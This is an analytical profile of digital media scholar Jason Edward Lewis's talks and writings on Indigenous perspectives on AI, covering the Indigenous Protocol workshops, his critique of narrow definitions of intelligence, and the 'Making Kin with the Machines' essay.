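# Jason Edward Lewis's talks, interviews and public lectures on Indigenous perspectives on AI

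## Who Jason Edward Lewis is and where he has spoken about AI

Jason Edward Lewis is a Hawaiian and Samoan poet, software designer and digital media scholar. He is a professor of computation arts at Concordia University in Montreal. Since 2018 he has argued in lectures, panels and interviews that AI should draw on Indigenous knowledge as well as Western knowledge. He has spoken to internet researchers, machine-learning engineers, festival-goers, Canadian public servants and Indigenous technologists. He also co-directs Abundant Intelligences, a six-year research programme on the same theme that runs until February 2029.

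Most of the talks build on two texts. In the 2018 essay "Making Kin with the Machines", Lewis and three co-authors proposed treating AI systems as possible relations. The other text is a position paper, edited by Lewis, that came out of two workshops in Honolulu in 2019.

### Stanford, Silicon Valley and Aboriginal Territories in Cyberspace

A white family in the Californian mountains adopted Lewis as a baby. He earned two degrees at Stanford, one in symbolic systems, the university's cognitive science programme, and one in German studies, where he concentrated on philosophy. Pascariu (2021), who profiled him ahead of a conference keynote, quotes him as saying that computing and philosophy both involve interpretation, or how two parties come to understand each other.

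Lewis's undergraduate adviser was Terry Winograd, an AI pioneer. In the Radical AI podcast episode *Indigenous AI 101 with Jason Edward Lewis*, Lewis recalled that Winograd was trying to understand why the prevailing models of intelligence kept failing, and had turned to philosophy, linguistics and the role of the body in thought. Lewis also took classes with David Rumelhart, who was doing early work on the neural networks from which today's AI models developed. This was decades before machine learning (building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing out its rules) became a large industry.

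Winograd persuaded the Institute for Research on Learning, an interdisciplinary lab in Silicon Valley, to give Lewis a fellowship meant for doctoral students. Pascariu reports that once a week the lab's anthropologists, linguists, engineers and designers watched the same five-minute video, and each explained what they saw in it from the perspective of their discipline. Lewis built prototypes and interfaces. He then went to Interval Research, a Palo Alto lab that the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had started with David Liddle, where he made a tool for annotating and comparing hundreds of recorded interviews with girls about how they liked to play. Lewis also worked at the telephone company US West and ran a research studio for a venture capital firm, according to the biography in Policy Horizons Canada's *Indigenous futures*.

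Lewis uses these years as evidence in his talks. On Radical AI, he described the people who build AI as mostly white men who have never had to worry about police surveillance. He granted that this was a generalisation but stood by it because he had spent a decade working among them. This is one insider's experience, and most of it dates from the 1990s.

In 1999 he met Skawennati, a Mohawk artist from Kahnawà:ke, near Montreal. Her project CyberPowWow exhibited Indigenous art in The Palace, an early online chat world. The two began talking about what it meant to be Indigenous in cyberspace and to use a technology that came out of a military, industrial and academic complex with a long history of harming Indigenous people. They founded Aboriginal Territories in Cyberspace, a research network, in 2005, according to Pascariu. Training was as much a part of its work as research, and its Skins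 workshops taught Indigenous teenagers to turn their communities' stories into video games.

Lewis says that teaching people to make web pages and games led him to look at the lower levels of the "stack", the layers of software and hardware on which every application rests. Someone who builds a page works within the limits of a lower layer, and other people set those limits, often for no deep reason. On Radical AI, he gave the example of the length of a text message, which an engineer in Germany had picked. (He said 140 characters, which was Twitter's limit. A text message holds 160.) If such choices are accidents of history, other people could have made them differently and still might. Lewis was already looking for places where he could change such choices when AI came back into fashion.

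### Four terms

Lewis told Radical AI that the word "Indigenous" is an abstraction, useful for talking about what many cultures have in common, but that speakers have to keep remembering that the cultures differ.

An *Indigenous protocol* is a community's customary rules for acting rightly towards people, animals, land and other beings. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) describes protocols as guidelines for starting, keeping up and developing relationships, including those with rocks and wind. Protocol covers both formal ceremony and how a grandchild behaves towards a grandparent. Lewis called it fractal because the same concern with right conduct appears between two people, within a clan and between nations.

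Lewis says the organisers considered several other words for the title. They chose "protocol" partly because engineers and scientists already use it. In computing, a protocol is a standard that lets machines exchange data, and in a laboratory it is the sequence of steps for an experiment. The Working Group cites a case that combines the customary and scientific senses, in which researchers in New Zealand used *tikanga*, Māori customary practice, to draw up rules for handling human brain tissue. The overlap is useful to Lewis's argument, but it can mislead, because a network protocol is meant to let strangers connect without knowing anything about each other, which is close to the opposite of what a protocol does in a clan.

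*Epistemology* is an account of how we know things and what counts as knowledge. Lewis explains it with the example of a river, from which people learn different things depending on what they take it to be. Someone who sees it as a body of water in a channel will ask how to use it, while someone who sees it as a teacher will look to it for knowledge about the surrounding land and how to live there.

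*Relationality* is the view that beings and knowledge exist through relationships, which carry duties on both sides. The position paper gives the example of Hawaiian genealogical chants, which tie the islands' people to their ancestors, the land and its other inhabitants. *Future imaginary* is Lewis's term for a community's shared picture of its future. He developed it to counter the habit of treating Indigenous people as belonging to the past, which he finds even in legislation.

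### The Honolulu workshops and the position paper

"Making Kin with the Machines" was written for an essay competition. Noelani Arista, a historian then at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, had sent Lewis the call for entries. When CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, invited proposals for workshops on AI and society, Arista suggested two more partners, Angie Abdilla and ʻŌiwi Parker Jones. Abdilla, a Trawlwoolway woman from Australia, had co-written a paper on how Aboriginal ways of passing on knowledge might inform robotics. Parker Jones belonged to the first generation to attend Hawaiian-language immersion schools. Three of the four organisers had ties to Hawaiʻi, and the islands lie about halfway between the participants from North America and those from Australia and New Zealand.

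According to the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, the first workshop took place on 1 and 2 March 2019 at a Hawaiian cultural centre in downtown Honolulu and a visualisation laboratory at the university. The participants spent most of it discussing what our relationship with AI should be from an Indigenous perspective. They sorted their answers under five themes. The first four were control over hardware and software, how to build anything ethically, respect for territory and language at the foundation of AI systems, and a place for art in working out values. The fifth was AI as *skabe*, a helper, somewhere between the slave of *Blade Runner* and the tyrant of *The Terminator*.

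A smaller group, about a dozen by Lewis's recollection, came back to write from 26 May to 1 June. The Working Group calls this an eight-day residency, but the dates cover seven days. Five of them also built a prototype app that recognises an object in a picture and gives its Hawaiian name.

Accounts of the attendance differ. The Working Group counts 35 people, the University of Hawaiʻi (2020) reports more than 30, and Old Ways, New's *Indigenous Protocol Artificial Position Paper released* gives forty Indigenous technologists. Thirty-five is the best figure because it comes from the organisers and Lewis also gave it. The podcast's automatic transcript then has him saying "three of us were Indigenous, five non-Indigenous", but he probably said "thirty", which would make the total 35. His "15 different communities" roughly matches the Working Group's list, which comes to fifteen if one removes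 repetitions and counts the Gadigal and Dunghutti peoples separately.

Lewis named CIFAR as the primary funder, and Davidson (2020), writing for CIFAR, confirms that its AI and Society programme supported the team. Old Ways, New, an Australian organisation that works with Abdilla, says it co-founded and funded the group in 2018, which is compatible with CIFAR being the primary funder.

CIFAR's workshops usually end in a policy paper, but Lewis and his colleagues decided that format would not suit them and produced something closer to an anthology. It is about two hundred pages long and has fourteen contributions, including scholarly essays, a set of design guidelines, poems, a creation story about an AI and notes on the app. Contributors wrote in whatever form they found most comfortable. A few unsigned texts, including the guidelines, represent the whole group. The contributors state that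 none of them speaks for their own community, let alone for Indigenous peoples in general.

Some participants wanted to build what they called holographic aunties, systems that would hold an elder's knowledge for later generations to consult. Others refused to do that to their own aunties because they feared a future in which the recording replaces the person. A single agreed statement would have had to leave one side out. The paper's cover is dated 30 January 2020, but CIFAR did not announce the paper until July, so some hosts date it to that summer.

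### What he offered to whom

Lewis said on Radical AI that when he brings up being Indigenous at all, he usually has to explain himself to the rest of the room, especially in technical settings. The workshops were a rare exception. What he chooses to talk about depends on the setting.

The earliest of Lewis's main appearances was the opening keynote of the Association of Internet Researchers' conference in Montreal in October 2018, which Bruns (2018) wrote up at the conference in *Towards Indigenous Understandings of Artificial Intelligence*. Lewis told an audience of scholars who study platforms and algorithms that white supremacy is part of society's basic structures, and that machine learning passes it on because new systems learn from old data. Towards the end, he proposed kinship with machines as a way out of this problem.

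In August 2019, Lewis and the Lakota artist Suzanne Kite appeared together at the digital arts festival MUTEK to discuss kinship. MUTEK's *Making Kin with the Machines* (2020) presents AI as a potential partner in a system of mutual respect.

Lewis set four readings for a two-hour seminar with historians at Cambridge in July 2020, including an account of how the Blackfoot language describes events and flows where English describes objects. The University of Cambridge (2020) reports that he also brought open questions, such as whether anyone can put Indigenous knowledge into computational form, and whether anyone should. Two discussants challenged him, and no other account of his talks records as much criticism. One of them, the political theorist Apolline Taillandier, wondered whether formalising Indigenous cultures would only absorb them into a liberal politics of inclusion under capitalism.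 Lewis agreed that this was a danger and said he planned to explore it in later research.

In December 2020, Lewis appeared at two workshops at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In *Indigenous Technological Sovereignty*, Lewis (2020) told an audience of engineers in advance that representation was important but that he wanted to discuss how Indigenous knowledge could change the design of AI itself.

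Policy Horizons Canada, which brings speakers on the future to federal public servants, invited Lewis to show how the future imaginary can help develop scenarios. The University of Ottawa's *Designing ethical AI through Indigenous-centred approaches* describes a conversation about the position paper and about widening a debate dominated by a few culturally similar laboratories. He spoke to designers and corporate ethnographers at EPIC2021 and Interaction23. ZHdK's *Future Imaginaries of Abundant Intelligences* announces the Interaction23 talk, on AI's "epistemology problem". MIT's *Jason Edward Lewis* (2021) lists him on a panel about open systems, whose organisers were interested in how he combines theory with making things.

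On podcasts, Lewis had time to discuss his life and give practical advice. He told Radical AI's listeners to study how the Hawaiian app's makers had worked together, and to stop assuming that software must serve everybody at once. On The Good Robot, he defined good technology as technology that responds to local conditions, though he acknowledged that people have benefited "mightily" from technology built for scale.

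With Indigenous audiences, Lewis has to explain why they should engage with AI at all, rather than show that Indigenous knowledge belongs in the discussion. In *Making space for Indigenous AI*, an interview in the Kahnawà:ke newspaper The Eastern Door, he says that not everyone agrees with his position and that his team are "not boosters". His reason for taking part is defensive, since he sees AI as coming anyway and thinks communities that ignore it will fare badly. He would rather they build their own systems than fight to be included in someone else's. In July 2025 he gave the closing reflections on both days of a gathering in Montreal at Mila, Quebec's AI institute. According to Mila's *Indigenous AI Gathering 2025* (2025), he had twenty-five minutes on the first day and ten on the second.

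### What survives of the talks

Radical AI and The Good Robot both published transcripts, which are the best written sources for his reasoning at length. Software produced the Radical AI transcript, which renders the Haudenosaunee Confederacy as "the Hood and Shonekan Confederacy". It is reliable for the general line of an argument but not for names and numbers. AIhub's *Radical AI podcast featuring Jason Edward Lewis* (2021) helps to date the episode to September 2021.

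The edited interviews, by Pascariu and The Eastern Door among others, quote Lewis directly, but the journalists chose which quotations to include. Listeners' notes are a less exact record. Bruns paraphrases without quotation marks, so a reader cannot tell whether Lewis himself called machine learning the place "where the philosophical shit hits the real-world fan". The Cambridge summary has the same weakness, though Lewis wrote the overview that precedes it.

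Abstracts show only what the organisers announced. The opening paragraph of MUTEK's abstract also appears, nearly word for word, in the position paper as a quotation from "Making Kin with the Machines", so it gives little information about the evening itself. MUTEK's *Jason Edward Lewis*, for the MUTEK Forum, gives his biography but no title or date. An author credit proves even less. Lewis is the fourth author of a conference abstract by Whaanga, Witehira and colleagues, in *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence*, but this does not show that he attended the conference.

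The only record of many of the smaller events is a list of talks that the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group kept from 2019 to 2021. The list contains errors, such as placing one May 2019 talk in both Edmonton and New Orleans. The Wikipedia article *Jason Edward Lewis* gives the dates of several press and radio items. EPIC makes its video available only to members.

| Date | Occasion | Audience | Format | What survives |
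|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Association of Internet Researchers, Montreal | Internet researchers | Keynote | Notes by Bruns |
| 4 April 2019 | 4th Space, Concordia University | University and public | Panel | Title |
| 16–18 May 2019 | HASTAC conference, Vancouver | Digital humanities scholars | Talk with Suzanne Kite | Title |
| 26–29 June 2019 | Native American and Indigenous Studies Association, Hamilton, New Zealand | Indigenous studies scholars | Panel | Title |
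| 21 August 2019 | MUTEK_IMG, Montreal | Digital artists | Keynote with Suzanne Kite | Video, abstract |
| 15 July 2020 | Histories of AI seminar, Cambridge | Historians of AI | Seminar | Lewis's overview, organisers' summary |
| 25 July 2020 | Beyond Festival, ZKM Karlsruhe | Art and design public | Panel, "AI as Relation" | Title |
| 10 December 2020 | Indigenous in AI, NeurIPS | Machine-learning researchers | Closing talk | Video, abstract |
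| 11 December 2020 | Resistance AI, NeurIPS | Machine-learning researchers | Panel | Listing |
| After the 2019 workshops | Horizons Talks, Policy Horizons Canada | Public servants | Lecture | Video, summary |
| After mid-2020 | University of Ottawa with CIFAR | Law and policy public | Conversation | Video, summary |
| 8 April 2021 | "Open Systems", MIT | Arts and technology public | Livestreamed panel | Announcement |
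| September 2021 | Radical AI | Podcast listeners | Interview | Automatic transcript |
| 1 October 2021 | Digital Earth | Online readers | Interview | Edited text |
| 2021 | EPIC2021 | Ethnographers in industry | Keynote | Members' video, profile by Pascariu |
| 2022 | The Good Robot | Podcast listeners | Interview | Transcript |
| 23 January 2023 | Native America Calling | Native radio audience | Broadcast | Title and date |
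| 2023 | Interaction23 | Interaction designers | Talk | Abstract |
| 2023 | Technically Human | Podcast listeners | Interview | Unconfirmed |
| 17 January 2025 | The Eastern Door | Kahnawà:ke readers | Press interview | Edited text |
| 15–16 July 2025 | Indigenous AI Gathering, Mila | Indigenous technologists and allies | Closing reflections | Programme |
| Undated | MUTEK Forum | Digital artists | Unstated | Biography |

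Since 2024, much of the public material about Lewis has been press coverage of Abundant Intelligences. Hawaiʻi Public Radio reported on the programme in February 2025. Ground News' *A new research program is Indigenizing artificial intelligence* (2026) collects sixteen articles from June 2026, most of them reprints of one story about Lewis. Its summary, which mentions a midterm report on the programme's first three years, is machine-written, so its account of his hopes for AI should not be taken as his own words.

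Lewis does not seem to have spoken at the second Indigenous AI Gathering on 16 and 17 July 2026, although Abundant Intelligences co-hosted it. A late draft of the schedule from Mila (2026) does not list him and assigns the final remarks to Benjamin Prud'homme. Mila's *Building on Year One* (2026), which counts more than 45 speakers, over 230 people in the room and another 600 online, does not mention him either. Kari Noe, who had illustrated the position paper six years earlier, was scheduled as a panellist.

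## His case that AI rests on too narrow an idea of intelligence

Lewis's critique begins with bias in software and ends with what the word "intelligence" means. He made it in pieces across talks, interviews and a journal article between 2018 and 2024, and some pieces are stronger than others.

### Bias as a feature

According to Bruns, Lewis compared society to the technical stack in the 2018 keynote. People at the top have no real way to escape the rules of the layers below. Old assumptions move up the stack through the data that new systems learn from, and social customs carry them forward in the same way. Lewis called this epistemological inertia. He concluded that white bias is a feature of society, not a bug.

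The comparison has a weakness, because engineers often build reliable layers on unreliable ones. The internet's basic layer loses packets of data, and the layer above it detects the gaps and has the missing packets resent. That repair works only because the packets are numbered, so the receiving computer can check whether a message is complete. With social bias, someone has to decide what the right output would have been, and that person grew up in the same society. Lewis also asked what new and different biases Indigenous designs would introduce, and he wanted people to be able to see where a system's assumptions came from.

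In The Good Robot's *Jason Edward Lewis on Indigenous Work in AI* (2022), he explained why the pattern is hard to see. Someone who has only ever lived in one North American town may notice that the non-white residents all live on one side of it, and there will be a local story about why. But the same division turns up in town after town, as a result of a complicated mix of legislation, custom, migration and conflict. Engineers who look for bias in a single data set are in much the same position. They have defined bias as a skew that mathematics can correct, but a system without that skew can still have terrible consequences.

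Lewis uses Britain's security cameras as an example. The cameras and the face recognition software may both work properly, but he sees the bias in the underlying decision that watching an entire town is an acceptable way to run a society.

This is a good argument against treating fairness as a property of code, but it has less to do with intelligence. "Bias" has come to mean something like a bad decision about what to build. People could object even if the cameras watched everyone equally, and a government with a very broad idea of intelligence could still install them.

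By 2023 Lewis was arguing that AI has an epistemology problem more than an ethics problem (Interaction23 abstract, published by ZHdK). He treated biased systems as symptoms of the assumption that the knower is a self-interested individual. In *Abundant intelligences*, Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) went further and wrote that the field does not have an ethics problem at all. Lewis can hardly mean this literally, because in a 2021 interview, Digital Earth's *Break the Digital Monoculture*, he said that the people who build AI were "operating in a fundamentally unethical manner", however many pledges they signed.

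Lewis's claim makes more sense as a claim about causes. He and his co-authors list the assumptions they find in computer systems, all of which an engineer can still hold after signing an ethics pledge: that the user is an individual who puts their own well-being first, that culture is a by-product, that one can separate a text from its context, and that knowledge is useful only as a means to an end.

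### Ten people in a thousand

Lewis also told Digital Earth that the statistical approach at the core of machine learning meant, "almost by definition", that smaller populations would come off badly. (His own wording was ruder.)

The Honolulu prototype gives the Hawaiian names of objects in photographs, and Lewis told Radical AI that the word for a backpack differs from island to island. Suppose the developers of a similar app have 1,000 photographs of backpacks, 990 with one island's word and 10 with another's, and the app cannot tell where a user lives. It has to give everybody the same word. The larger group's word is right 99% of the time and the other word 1% of the time, so training for overall accuracy will produce an app that scores 99% but is wrong about all ten photographs from the smaller group. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced, because a gain of one percentage point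 on the larger group raises overall accuracy as much as a gain of 99 points on the smaller one.

An engineer would reply that developers should judge the app by its error rate for each group, not by its overall accuracy. Those rates are 0% and 100%, which makes the failure obvious. The developers can then reweight the data, counting each of the ten photographs 99 times so that both islands carry equal weight. Reweighting alone would not fix this app, because either word would then score 50%. If the developers also give the app the user's island as an input, it can learn both words. So "almost by definition" is too strong, because engineers can choose to minimise something other than the average error.

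They still have only ten photographs, and counting each one 99 times also magnifies any mistake in its label 99 times. Ten more photographs for testing would also prove little, since an app that is wrong a quarter of the time will still get ten out of ten about once in eighteen attempts. Lewis and colleagues treat the shortage as a research problem. They propose new training methods for languages with little data, and expect the work to raise questions that mainstream researchers would not have thought of.

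As with the cameras, Lewis's answer to the engineer is that the correction happens at the wrong level. An engineer who reweights takes the groups, the labels and the purpose for granted. That may do little harm in an app for Hawaiian nouns, but in face recognition a successful correction makes police cameras better at tracking the minority they used to misidentify.

### What the definitions say

Lewis told Digital Earth that he found an exchange in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* depressing. In 2019 the journal, which covers research on AI that can handle any kind of task, published a definition of intelligence, followed by twenty responses. He said all of them took intelligence to mean "rational self-serving goal seeking", which he acknowledged was his own shorthand.

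The definition came from Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, whose *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". It does not require a system to serve itself. Calling it "rational" is fair, because Wang places his work among theories that treat intelligence as a form of rationality. Goals also appear throughout the older definitions he collects. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, described AI as the study of methods for achieving goals when the available information is complex.

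Lewis's criticism applies better to Wang's rules for a good definition. Wang says the definition must not depend on anything specific to humans, including social and historical properties, because it would then rule out intelligent animals, aliens and machines. Lewis also objects to human-centredness and wants to recognise intelligence outside humans. But Wang removes culture to find what all intelligent things have in common, while Lewis thinks culture is a large part of what makes an action intelligent.

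At least one of the responses contradicts Lewis's summary. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, argued for a "big tent" in which many definitions coexist. He pointed out that people now distinguish several types of human intelligence, such as spatial and emotional, and warned that definitions can exclude. His preferred definition of AI mentions bodies as well as nervous systems. Much of this is close to Lewis's own view. Another response, *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), fits Lewis's criticism better, since it suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role.

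Other researchers had rejected the single scale before the exchange began, so Lewis was wrong that everybody agreed on it. *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?* (2017), for example, plots four kinds of intelligence, including swarm and social intelligence, on separate axes. But he was largely right about what the field treats as normal. Rachel Gardner (2025), writing for Cambridge's computer science department, quotes a robotics researcher's complaint that the standard textbooks still present AI as "a solitary machine confronting a non-social environment".

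In 2024 Lewis and his co-authors criticized a more suitable target, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up the reward the agent can expect in every environment a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. Lewis and his colleagues approve of making intelligence depend on both the agent and its surroundings. They object that the definition treats the agent as already complete and leaves out the relationships that formed it. The formula does leave those relationships out, but it doesn't justify the description "self-serving", because the reward can stand for anything, including someone else's welfare.

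They then point out that Legg and Hutter based their definition partly on a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994, which also compared racial groups by average IQ. Gottfredson had sent it to 131 researchers, of whom 52 signed. According to Lewis and colleagues, only ten of the signatories were experts in measuring intelligence, and twenty had received money from the Pioneer Fund, the main backer of attempts to prove Black people genetically inferior. This history is a good reason to distrust people who rank human beings on one scale, but it does not refute Legg and Hutter's formula, which contains no IQ scores and would be the same without Gottfredson's statement.

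### From impoverished to abundant

Lewis calls the narrow view "impoverished intelligence" and proposes "abundant intelligences" instead. He told The Good Robot that he was far from the first to make the argument, and credited the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have several distinct intelligences. Researchers later discussed how to make the different kinds computable, until machine learning displaced most of that work. Lewis says that machine-learning researchers still admit in their papers that theirs is only one approach, but forget this when they talk to journalists or seek funding.

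Gardner's intelligences are abilities of individual people. Lewis adds that communities set different standards, so being an intelligent member of the Hawaiian community is not necessarily the same as being an intelligent member of American society. He would also ask whether someone's actions contribute to the well-being of the people around them and of the territory they live on. He thinks the difference is easier to see from Indigenous people's position, but he does not think they have "some lock on the right way to do this".

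Drawing on Gardner creates a problem for Lewis. In *Are all Intelligences Equal?*, Gardner recalls that Robert Sternberg created measures for his own rival theory, while Gardner "largely desisted". Engineers who want to build an intelligence that nobody has measured will struggle to know when they have succeeded. Lewis could answer that his criticism extends to the demand for measurement, since he and his co-authors say that engineers favour whatever is easy to compute over what suits the situation. Somebody still has to judge whether a prototype works, and Lewis and his co-authors give that job to a community's knowledge holders, who would test the system and send it back for changes.

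"Abundant" also means more than "many". Lewis and colleagues define it through generosity, reciprocity and regeneration, by which they mean leaving more for future generations than one takes. A definition that includes these virtues excludes a clever swindler, or an AI system that is extremely good at something harmful, and people who worry about AI need a word for that kind of ability. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, suggests how to keep part of the idea, the rejection of a single scale. It describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, much as Legg and Hutter do, but denies that a single number can capture it.

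### Who is teaching?

Lewis also objects to the word "learning". He said on Radical AI that in machine learning, the learning "just kind of happens" with data and algorithms, and nobody asks who is doing the teaching. With children, that is the first thing parents want to know. Who does the teaching is also why aunties and uncles matter so much in Indigenous cultures. Lewis, who had two teenage sons at the time, said they would accept from a relative exactly what they ignored from him. He would rather the field called itself statistical analysis. Wang, who works in the field, partly agrees, saying that its usual notion of learning, in which one algorithm uses data to produce another, is arguably a restricted version of what people do.

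Lewis did say that researchers had not asked "up until recently", and he was right to hedge. Companies now refine their chat models with ratings of their answers, some from paid workers and some from other models, and staff write down how a model ought to behave, so these models do have teachers. His question is now a practical one: who the raters are, where the companies hire them and what instructions they get.

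### Pattern recognition and the Riemann hypothesis

In the same 2021 episode, Lewis said that machine learning "doesn't really have anything to do with intelligence. It's pattern recognition." He did not object to Canada spending public money on statistics, only to calling it AI. In an episode of The Good Robot released four months later, he was milder, saying that machine learning was "not the only way to behave intelligently in the world", which implies that it is one way. He also described a conversation with a knowledge keeper who was excited by a machine's ability to find patterns that people cannot see and compared it to having a vision.

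The harsher version is no longer tenable. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The next day the community around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Mathematicians had been looking for a proof for more than 160 years, so Claude had no existing one to recognise. Claude did come out of statistical training, but Lewis's own warning about looking at the wrong level applies here. Knowing how engineers made Claude tells us as little about what it can do as knowing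 that a camera network's code is clean tells us about whether the network is just.

AI has also succeeded outside mathematics. In a *Nature* article, Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argue that current AI already has general intelligence, partly because the best systems can do many kinds of task. A philosopher who discusses the article in a blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), disputes some of the details and has deeper doubts about the question itself. As recently as 2024, Lewis and colleagues wrote that researchers usually treated talk of artificial general intelligence as esoteric.

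A larger part of Lewis's case is also weaker now. In 2021 he thought that machine learning had brought back the "really brittle model" of intelligence that Winograd had doubted. The 2024 article likewise attributes the breakdown of systems in real situations to gaps in mainstream research. AI has since become far more capable without its makers having to adopt a broader definition of intelligence first. If the claim was that the narrow idea would stop engineers from building powerful systems, this progress counts against it.

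It may still influence what those systems are good at. Mathematics is especially suited to goal-seeking because the goal is fixed, a computer can check the answer, and a proof that holds in one place holds everywhere. No program can check in the same way whether a machine has behaved properly towards an elder or a river. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* cautions against inferring broad abilities from excellence at one type of task, or a lack of them from an obvious blunder. The proof does not affect the small-population argument, and a more capable AI makes the camera argument more pressing.

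The idea that intelligence exists in relationships holds up reasonably well, since Alpöge guided the approach and other people checked the result. But in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so any relational account has to allow for an AI partner that can outpace the person working with it.

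Lewis's fullest statement of his position is the 2024 article, which predates the proof by two years and discusses generative AI mainly for its environmental cost, so it doesn't show whether he would still call a system like Claude pattern recognition. He and his co-authors acknowledge that the constructive half of their case, combining Indigenous knowledge with computing, may turn out to be too difficult or may not change AI research in the ways they think necessary. They think the experiment is worth running anyway, if only to find out where the limits are.

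## Kinship with machines and the responsibilities it brings

In 2017 Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, published "Resisting Reduction", a manifesto criticising technologists who believe computers will eventually be able to simulate the whole messy world. Lewis, the historian Noelani Arista, the Cree performance artist Archer Pechawis and the Lakota artist Suzanne Kite agreed with Ito that everything is connected, but noticed that he still wrote approvingly of designing AI around human well-being. Their 2018 reply, "Making Kin with the Machines", starts from the belief that humans are neither the height nor the centre of creation. It proposes a circle of relationships wide enough to include robot dogs, the background programs that keep networks running, and AI.

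The essay was one of the winners of a competition for responses to Ito, according to Adjacent's *There Is No “Artificial” Intelligence* (2019). *Against Reduction* (Arista, Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2021) reprinted it as the opening chapter. Bruns noted that Lewis ended his 2018 keynote with the essay's last line, that we flourish only when all of our kin flourish.

Lewis has no section of his own in the essay. The four authors share the opening and the ending, and the other three each give a first-person account in the middle. When Lewis presents the argument in talks, he is partly passing on ideas from those three accounts, which do not entirely agree.

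### Taro, record players and stones

Arista begins with the Hawaiian story of Hāloa. The sky father and his daughter had a stillborn child, and the taro plant grew from the child's buried body. Their second child was also named Hāloa. The taro has fed the younger brother's people ever since, and they owe it respect in return, so Hawaiians avoid arguing when poi (pounded taro) is on the table. Arista suggests thinking of AI as *ʻĀIna*, a pun on *ʻāina*, the land that nourishes people. She judges a relationship by whether it is *pono*, or rightly balanced. She thinks the relationship with AI is not *pono* when people imagine AI as a tool or slave that adds to its developers' wealth and *mana* (power and prestige), because that also upsets the balance between people.

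Pechawis starts from the grammar of Plains Cree, which sorts everything into animate and inanimate without ranking one above the other. Things can change category. A record player is animate but a record is not, and certain toys are animate only while a child is playing with them. Everything in either category has a place in *wahkohtowin*, or kinship. When Pechawis asked the language keeper Keith Goulet whether Cree people would accept AIs as kin, Goulet immediately began explaining how to address them. A younger one would be *nisîmis*, "my younger brother or sister". Asked whether he would accept one himself, he said yes, "but with a proviso", and added that he would not treat a baby giraffe the way he treats his baby grandchild.

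The argument about stones comes from Kite's section. In the Lakota tradition she describes, stones are ancestors that see, know and speak. Computers are also made from materials taken out of the ground, so anyone who forms a relationship with AI also forms one with the mines. Adjacent gives the example of coltan, a metal ore used in electronics. People who think of it only as a resource find it easier to overlook the wars over it. Kite also writes that spirits come from the stars and that human beings cannot create them, so if a machine has a spirit, it did not come from an engineer. The Lakota have a ceremony for making relatives, the *huŋká*, but it is for human relatives. An ethnographer Kite quotes says that someone who wants to go through it should give away everything they own.

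Arista would have a developer ask who gains power from a system. Pechawis would have the developer examine the values of the people writing the code, and he wants programming languages grounded in Cree understanding. Kite would start with the mining of raw materials. She and Pechawis also differ on who counts as a relative. Pechawis concludes from Goulet's answer that acceptance of an AI depends partly on how human or how natural it seems. Kite says that which entities qualify is irrelevant, because non-humans do not have a lower status.

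### From stones to judgements

Lewis told Radical AI that his own version of this argument grew out of a reading course on Lakota thought with Kite, his doctoral student. If the Lakota have relationships with stones, he reasoned, those relationships extend to other things from the earth, including the materials in a computer. Most people no longer see this connection by the time they hold the finished device. He added that people now let these machines make judgements about them on a large scale. He thinks this is new, though he said he would like to hear from historians of technology. Either way, he concluded, people must "recognize that we have a relationship and conduct that relationship mindfully".

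The two steps support different conclusions. The first applies to a toaster or a landmine as much as to an AI system, and it will persuade only people who already have relationships with stones, which not all Indigenous people have. Lewis told The Good Robot that, as Kite puts it, every stone can speak but "only some will speak to you", while other traditions form no relationships with stones.

The second step singles out AI and does not depend on any view of stones. But companies were using credit scores to judge people on a large scale before machine learning took off, and a borrower has a relationship with the scoring company without being its kin. This step gives people a reason to be careful with AI and to demand care from those who run it, but it does not make AI a relative.

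Lewis told Digital Earth that protocols show people the proper way to make and maintain kinship. On The Good Robot, he added that they determine who may speak to a being and what that person should know about earlier conversations with it. He also rejected the idea that kinship puts everyone on the same level, with people "hanging out with the trees". So a community may or may not establish kinship with a machine, and under his argument, communities without such protocols have only the weaker duty of care. He recalled that participants in the Honolulu workshops discussed whether kinship with AI was "just a metaphor", but he did not claim that they had settled the question.

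### Who answers for a relative?

Gabriella Garcia wrote about Lewis and Kite's MUTEK keynote for Adjacent, a journal at New York University. Lewis told her that the word "artificial" sets humans above the rest of creation and lets them distance themselves from AI. He said that people who see AI as a tool do not have to think of it as "a product of human effort". In Garcia's paraphrase, this allows developers and users to hand responsibility to the machine. Lewis also asked the audience what kind of engineering produces things that people's lives depend on but the engineers do not really understand.

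This complaint is surprising, because both words usually draw attention to people. "Artificial" means made by people, and calling something a tool puts the responsibility on whoever uses it. But that can leave out the maker, just as nobody blames the company that made a hammer for a broken window. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to decide who loses their benefits. The vendor can say that the office misused its tool, while the office can say that it only followed the software. If no one understands how the model reached its decision, both may be sincere. Lewis is right that the maker can be overlooked in such a case, even if the word "artificial" has little to do with it.

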